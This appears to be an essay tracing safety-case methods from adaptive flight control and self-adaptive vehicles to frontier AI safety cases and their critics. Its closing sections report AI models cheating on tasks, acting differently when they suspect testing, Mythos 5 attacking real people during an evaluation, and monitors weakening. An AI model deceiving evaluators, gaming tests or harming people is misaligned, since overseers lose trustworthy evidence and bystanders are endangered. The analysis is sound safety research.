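The case for letting software learn in service is stronger in flight control. If a drone's wing is damaged, a controller that learns how the drone now flies might keep it in the air. Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, including Kelly and McDermid, outlined safety arguments for such controllers in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (2007), a report written as part of a project for NASA.

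The report starts with an example in which engineers develop the program that runs a neural network to the strictest level of DO-178B, the standard for airborne software, and show that it contains no errors. They still don't know what the aircraft will do, because its behaviour depends on what the network has learned. The group suggested calling a system "adaptive" when a conventional safety argument about it could mislead.

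They divided flight into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. An adaptive controller is useful mainly because it enlarges the middle region, saving some aircraft that a conventional controller would lose. The core argument is that it brings this benefit without adding risk. One version has four parts:

- in normal flight, the adaptive controller behaves like a conventional one, apart from differences too small to matter
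- it does the same in abnormal conditions that a conventional controller can handle
- it keeps the aircraft safe in some conditions where a conventional controller would fail
- the features added for those emergencies cannot make ordinary flight more dangerous.

Engineers can test the two controllers side by side for the first two parts. For the third, they have to simulate damage and argue that their scenarios are realistic and hard enough. The fourth may be the most difficult if the controller switches into a special mode after damage. No sensor detects damage directly, so the software has to infer it from how the aircraft moves, and a false alarm could trigger emergency behaviour in a healthy aircraft.

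An alternative is to base the safety argument mainly on a separate monitor that keeps the aircraft within safe limits, whatever the adaptive part does. The obvious limits, such as a cap on how fast each control surface moves, could prevent the adaptive part from keeping a damaged aircraft in the air, because that may require unusual movements. The group concluded that the limits should apply to the motion of the whole aircraft, but admitted that they lacked the expertise to say how far this was possible.

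The group acknowledged that the outlines were weak in general. Patterns normally come from arguments that have already worked, but no safety case for an adaptive flight controller existed, so the group reasoned from first principles and thought it "highly improbable" that every pattern would last. Alexander, Kelly, Kurd and McDermid developed the outlines into GSN patterns later in 2007. The comparison with a conventional controller also limits where the argument can be used. It suits flight control, where good conventional controllers exist, but much modern machine learning does jobs that no conventional program does well.

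Kelly also worked with Martin Hall-May and Robert Alexander on systems of systems, such as a military force of aircraft, drones and ground vehicles under separate control. Each unit can be safe alone and still contribute to an accident, for example by acting on outdated information from another unit. Hall-May and Kelly broke down an overall safety policy into rules for individual units, while Alexander simulated many interacting units to look for hazards that analysing each unit separately would miss.

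### Completing the argument while the system runs

Limits that engineers fix in advance may be wrong by the time they matter, because wear or damage can change which behaviour is safe. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, therefore proposed managing risk while the engine runs. The next step was to update the argument as well. A dynamic assurance case is one that the system partly completes or updates during operation. (An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can also cover requirements such as energy use.)

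Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, including Kelly and Habli, presented a method called ENTRUST in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). They tested it on two systems, one of which was a simulated unmanned underwater vehicle that gathers ocean data with three sensors. Operators cannot reach such a vehicle during a mission, so its controller has to respond to sensor faults on its own, by switching sensors on or off and changing the vehicle's speed. The controller monitors the vehicle, analyses the options, plans a change and carries it out.

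The designers begin with a GSN pattern for self-adaptive software. They fill in what they can before launch and leave marked gaps for the rest.

| Claim | When the evidence arrives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never locks up and always finishes an adaptation it starts | Design time | Exhaustive check of a model of the controller |
| The vehicle stops if the controller finds no acceptable configuration within 2 seconds | Design time | The same kind of check |
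| The vehicle takes at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres | Run time | Probability calculations using current sensor rates |
| The sensors use at most 120 joules every 10 metres | Run time | The same calculations |
| No other acceptable configuration has a lower cost | Run time | A comparison of all acceptable configurations |

In one test the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slows to one a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors together now take only about 18 measurements (5 × 3.6) over that distance. That would be too few even if all were accurate, and the group calculated that only about 13 would be.

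The controller puts the new rate into its model and checks 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each). It discards any that would break the measurement or energy limit. It ranks the rest by *E* + 200/*s*, lowest first, where *E* is the sensors' energy use in joules over 10 metres and *s* is the speed in metres per second. The second term penalises slower missions. The best option uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second, and together the two sensors take about 28 every 10 metres, so the vehicle meets its target if at least 71% are accurate. Measuring uses about 77 joules, which leaves enough energy within the limit to switch sensors. The controller fills the gaps in the argument with the new configuration and the calculation results, and stores each completed version for people to inspect.

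Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds of computing time, within the 2-second limit. Over 2,100 simulated seconds, the controller also coped with the failure of sensor 2 and the simultaneous failure of sensors 2 and 3. A vehicle that kept its original settings would have fallen to 7 accurate measurements every 10 metres during the worst period. But computing time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Six sensors with the same speeds would give 1,323 configurations, and the group considered its software suitable only for systems with hundreds of configurations.

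These results are good evidence that a machine can complete a prepared argument quickly and correctly. It's less clear how much safety the completed argument adds. The controller updates only the configuration and the evidence, not the goals, so a hazard that the designers missed will still be missing after every update. The controller also uses the same sensor model to choose the configuration and to produce the evidence for it, which a reviewer using Kelly's 2007 tests would call a dependency. If the model is wrong about accuracy at 3.2 metres per second, the choice and its justification will both be wrong.

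Calinescu and colleagues assumed that the vehicle and its requirements were sound, and left both to ordinary safety work. They themselves judged whether the assurance cases were valid, before any trial in real conditions. The method also depends on a safe state to fall back on. An underwater vehicle can stop and wait, and the group's second test system, for currency trading, can decline to trade, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state.

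### The Assuring Autonomy International Programme

In January 2018 York began a five-year programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, with £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, and about £2 million from the university. Kelly belonged to the team and presented the programme in September 2018. In his slides, Kelly, in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, listed the problems as questions:

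- How can engineers see enough of what an AI has learned to assure its safety?
- How should they reason about learning in operation, and can they do so beforehand or only while the system runs?
- How should they deal with interactions with people and other systems?
- How can they assure a system's normal functions, when safety engineering has traditionally focused on failures?
- What are the right criteria for accepting such a system?

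His earlier work had partly answered several of these questions, but only for small networks or for changes the designers had foreseen. The question about normal functions applies well beyond AI, as the Nimrod fire suggests. The 2007 outlines had suggested that, to be accepted, an adaptive system should be at least as safe as a conventional one. A self-driving car has no conventional controller to match, so society has to decide which human drivers to compare it with and how much better it should be.

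The programme worked largely through demonstration projects. The first five covered care robots, construction machines, factory robots, medication in a hospital intensive care unit, and road vehicles. Kelly said many of the technical problems had no known solutions and stressed that the programme could not solve them alone. He left York in June 2019, too early to shape most of the work that followed.

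The programme's best-known result is a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins and other York researchers published in 2021. It uses Kelly's notation and the idea of safety case patterns, though it is not his work. AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence for a GSN pattern. The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, so Kelly's question about learning in operation largely does not arise. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which succeeded the programme, offers AMLAS as free, voluntary guidance.

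The University of York cites Uber's use of GSN in the safety case for its self-driving vehicles. The top goal in Uber's diagram was that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Beneath it were goals that they drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and deserve trust. The continuous improvement goal made maintenance part of the safety argument, since Uber had to show that it would find and correct problems in service. Uber published the argument's structure without the evidence, so outsiders could examine the reasoning but could not tell whether the vehicles met the goals.

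## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Uber could say what its vehicles were for, but a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) might write software for one user and answer medical questions for the next. Researchers started to propose safety cases for such models in 2024, five years after Kelly left York. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about frontier AI, so his influence on this work comes through his methods and the people who adopted them.

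### The first proposals

Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published one of the earliest proposals, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, in March 2024. They described four arguments a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. They defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

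Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) cite Kelly in *Safety cases for frontier AI* for the idea that a safety case must explain why its information gives enough assurance, which a collection of test results or a checklist of good practice does not do. They also cite him on why safety cases replaced rule-following in some industries after a series of accidents.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a current model uses an inability argument, in which the developer sets a limit for each dangerous capability and shows by testing that the model stays below all of them. The sketch treats the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the arithmetic used earlier for the Nimrod, it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the risk is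 below this threshold. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the reasoning that connects the tests to the harm, which is the part of a safety case that Kelly found engineers neglecting. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their sketch would be sufficient for a real model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers helped write a template that uses Claims, Argument, Evidence instead of GSN to argue that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched a case for a harder claim, that a model able to sabotage research inside an AI company would not do so. Developers would train the model through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers, and would keep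 training it during deployment so that it stays honest.

### York's criticism

Two international reviews, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, now define safety cases by citing the two 2024 papers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that much of the method has been lost. All three work at York, and they cite Kelly's thesis and his 2008 article on the seven traps. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. The three argue that this justification no longer applies if the researchers leave out those industries' methods.

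Their main complaint is that the AI proposals start the safety case too late. In these proposals, a developer typically tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that release is safe. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and crash-free test flights are only one part of the argument. A safety case should likewise start before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

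This criticism is mostly fair to the 2024 papers. Clymer and colleagues said they focused on deployment decisions, though developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues also used deployment as their main example, but noted that some industries begin the safety case before development and keep updating it. The safety case in their sketch expires once the model's capabilities have grown by more than a set margin, and the developer must then write a new one. The criticism fits the debate proposal least well, because that argument depends on both how developers train the model and what they do after release.

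The York researchers also object to claims that rest on evidence without any argument in between. Their example is "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", a claim in the cyberattack template. The rest of the template does contain an argument, which runs from ways an attacker might use the model, through tasks that stand in for those attacks, to test results. GSN also allows a claim to rest directly on evidence, as in the press example, where an inspection report supports the claim about the safety cage. An inspector can settle whether a cage surrounds the belts, but the cyberattack claim is too strong for any test report to establish, because it rules out all risk of a new kind of attack.

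Some of their other objections are weaker. They criticise UK AISI researchers for proposing a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of a model's life affect one another. But Kelly himself divided safety cases into modules, and used contracts and additional modules to deal with interactions. They also criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, arguing that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence had rejected them. But Clymer and colleagues used the term to mean a rival argument that the system is dangerous, whereas Haddon-Cave had used it as a new name for the safety case. Such a rival argument could help with what Kelly called the imbalance of skills.

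### A GSN argument for a frontier model

Feakins and colleagues drew their own argument in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The system, the impact and the context are placeholders to be filled in, as in one of Kelly's patterns. The context might be critical transport infrastructure or public release through a programming interface.

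The strategy is to argue over a list of hazardous events, and the diagram develops two of them. One is deceptive alignment, in which, roughly, a model with unwanted goals behaves well to get through training or testing. The other is output that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The argument has to use one of two published definitions of deceptive alignment, and evidence against deceptive alignment under one definition may not count under the other. A confidence argument must also show that the list of hazardous events is complete and relevant.

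For each event, the argument then divides into three goals: sufficient controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. The table gives simplified versions of some of the more specific claims that support these goals. Feakins and colleagues used "X" as a placeholder for the figures in the evidence.

| Hazardous event | Claim | Evidence to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Debate, or supervision of the model's reasoning steps, made its stated reasoning more faithful | An X% increase in faithfulness |
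| Deceptive alignment | Examining the model's internal workings improved understanding of its awareness of its situation | Signs of such awareness in under X% of examples |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after deployment detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy compared with human checks |
| CBRN output | Steps taken before training limit what the model can produce | X% fewer harmful outputs than earlier models after data filtering |
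| CBRN output | Written rules and oversight limit harmful output | More than X hours of manual attack before the safeguards fail |
| CBRN output | Identity checks keep malicious users away from relevant material | Different levels of access for different users |

This structure lets a reviewer quickly see whether a developer has relied on one stage and neglected the others. Filling in every X would still not complete the argument, because a 40% fall in harmful output, for example, does not show that the risk is "sufficiently controlled" unless someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Several evidence boxes also contain claims, such as that written rules help prevent attacks on the safeguards, although Feakins and colleagues explain that a GSN solution only refers to data or results.

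Much of the evidence for the development stage also comes from testing the trained model. Filtering the training data is a design decision, but developers learn how well it worked by testing the result. A safety case that covers a model's whole life gives developers more chances to reduce a hazard, but they still depend on behavioural tests nearly as much as before.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is especially hard when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity then appears infinite, so even a negligible probability seems unacceptable. They suggest the ALARP principle, which requires developers to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further is disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the developer could never stop. Someone has to set a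 finite limit first, as Buhl and colleagues did in their sketch.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report compiles the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company. It covers incidents, interviews with employees, whether the company kept its commitments, and any risks that the evidence is too weak to rule out. It does not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Independent experts would review the report and check what the company had removed from the public version.

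Greenblatt worries most that writing a safety case makes researchers think like advocates. He expects this to be worse at AI companies, which would probably carry on even if they failed to make a good case, and would want the document to make them look good. Leveson makes a similar point about confirmation bias, to which Greenblatt adds commercial pressure.

Greenblatt also sets out the best argument against his view. It holds that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and that evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse. If so, a company's inability to show that its model is safe sounds like a reason to stop, while a lack of compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that these would provoke strong action. He would accept a safety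 case inside the risk report, where critics could challenge it, and he wants companies to admit when they can no longer make one.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This describes well what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will actually write. The Nimrod safety case supports his prediction. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* reports Haddon-Cave's finding that the purpose and philosophy of safety cases were clearly defined, but the Nimrod team still treated theirs as paperwork. Greenblatt's compromise, which uses both a report and a safety case, seems better than either alone, because the report would contain the unwelcome evidence and the safety case would keep the burden of proof on the company.

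According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Its current policy relies on recurring Risk Reports with external review. The first report was 104 pages long, and the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recommends adding a section on why the company left certain risks out. Google DeepMind's process still includes safety cases, according to Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, while OpenAI reviews safeguards against categories of severe harm.

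By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the quality of twelve developers' policies as low, with a median score of about 18%, and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers.

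UK AISI, a government body, tests some models before release. METR also refers to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to California's Senate Bill 53, neither of which prescribes a notation for safety arguments.

### Open-ended use and unknown hazards

A safety case needs a context and a list of hazards. Kelly's point about the house brick applies even more to general-purpose models, because people use them for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues allow "widespread deployment" as the context, but this rules out very little. Lee and colleagues add that a model's risks change with its instructions, with further training and with the software around it, so a hazard list may be out of date soon after the developer writes it.

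Some hazards also involve an opponent, because users deliberately search for ways around a model's safeguards. Kelly did some work on this with Alexander and Hawkins in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (2017). They warned of practical challenges in extending safety cases to security and of significant differences between the two fields.

Researchers have tried to adapt the method in at least two ways. One is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins, McDermid and four others, which starts from the whole system in its setting. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, combines social and technical reasoning, and keeps established principles such as matching effort to risk. It covers narrow systems and general-purpose models in open settings.

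Lee and colleagues start from the kinds of claim, argument and evidence that AI developers have. Their patterns cover safety arguments that involve discovering capabilities through tests, comparisons where no correct answer exists, frequent updates, and decisions based on risk thresholds. Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Experts may disagree about the right result, so a developer may only be able to argue that the system is no worse than the existing process. The 2007 outlines for adaptive flight controllers made a similar comparison, but with conventional controllers that engineers already understood well. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have certified the process an AI system replaces.

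The BIG argument seems better suited to a hospital that installs a model for one purpose, because the hospital can describe its patients, staff and procedures. The model's developer cannot do this for every customer, so it would benefit more from the patterns for discovery and updates. Neither approach can ensure that the list of hazards is complete.

### A claim that rests on behavioural tests

Suppose a developer claims that its model does not deceive its operators in ordinary use, and the evidence is 1,000 tests in which it never did. The confidence arguments that Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues devised can show how strongly those tests support the claim. This example is an illustration, not Kelly's own view.

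In UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. If the same were true of the developer's tests, their results could still be accurate, but it would be less certain that they show how the model behaves outside tests, because a model may behave differently when it does not suspect it is being tested.

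In the worst case, good behaviour in a recognised test provides no evidence, so only the 200 of the 1,000 tests that the model did not recognise can be used. Finding no deception in 1,000 tests would rule out, with 95% confidence, a deception rate above about 0.3%. Finding none in 200 would rule out only rates above about 1.5%, and only if those tests resemble ordinary use. The worst case may be too harsh, since a model can recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway.

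Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that added a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, chosen because it had produced a telling result before, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how common it is.

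Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2, included readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, these readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The York diagram has a box for this kind of evidence, which requires signs of awareness in under X% of examples. On a comparable measure, this model would pass only if X were above 43, and a threshold that high would make the box close to useless.

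The developer also could not rely on the model to say when it had noticed a test. In the UK AISI tests that IAPS describes, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Bad behaviour still counts as evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated. A model can also mistake ordinary use for a simulation, so one deceptive act in the 1,000 tests would have counted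 heavily against the developer's claim.

After these results, the developer could hardly defend the remaining assurance deficit by arguing that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist. The developer could instead argue that the rest of the safety case would hold anyway, but that requires other safeguards that work even if the model is deceptive. Monitoring is one such safeguard, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

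The developer could strengthen the evidence by running each test with and without signs that it is a test, and reporting the difference. It could also build tests from records of real use, which the model might find harder to recognise as tests. Until then, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the model did not deceive its operators in scenarios it often suspected were tests. Under Kelly's method, the developer would write that claim into the diagram and check whether the goals above it still hold.
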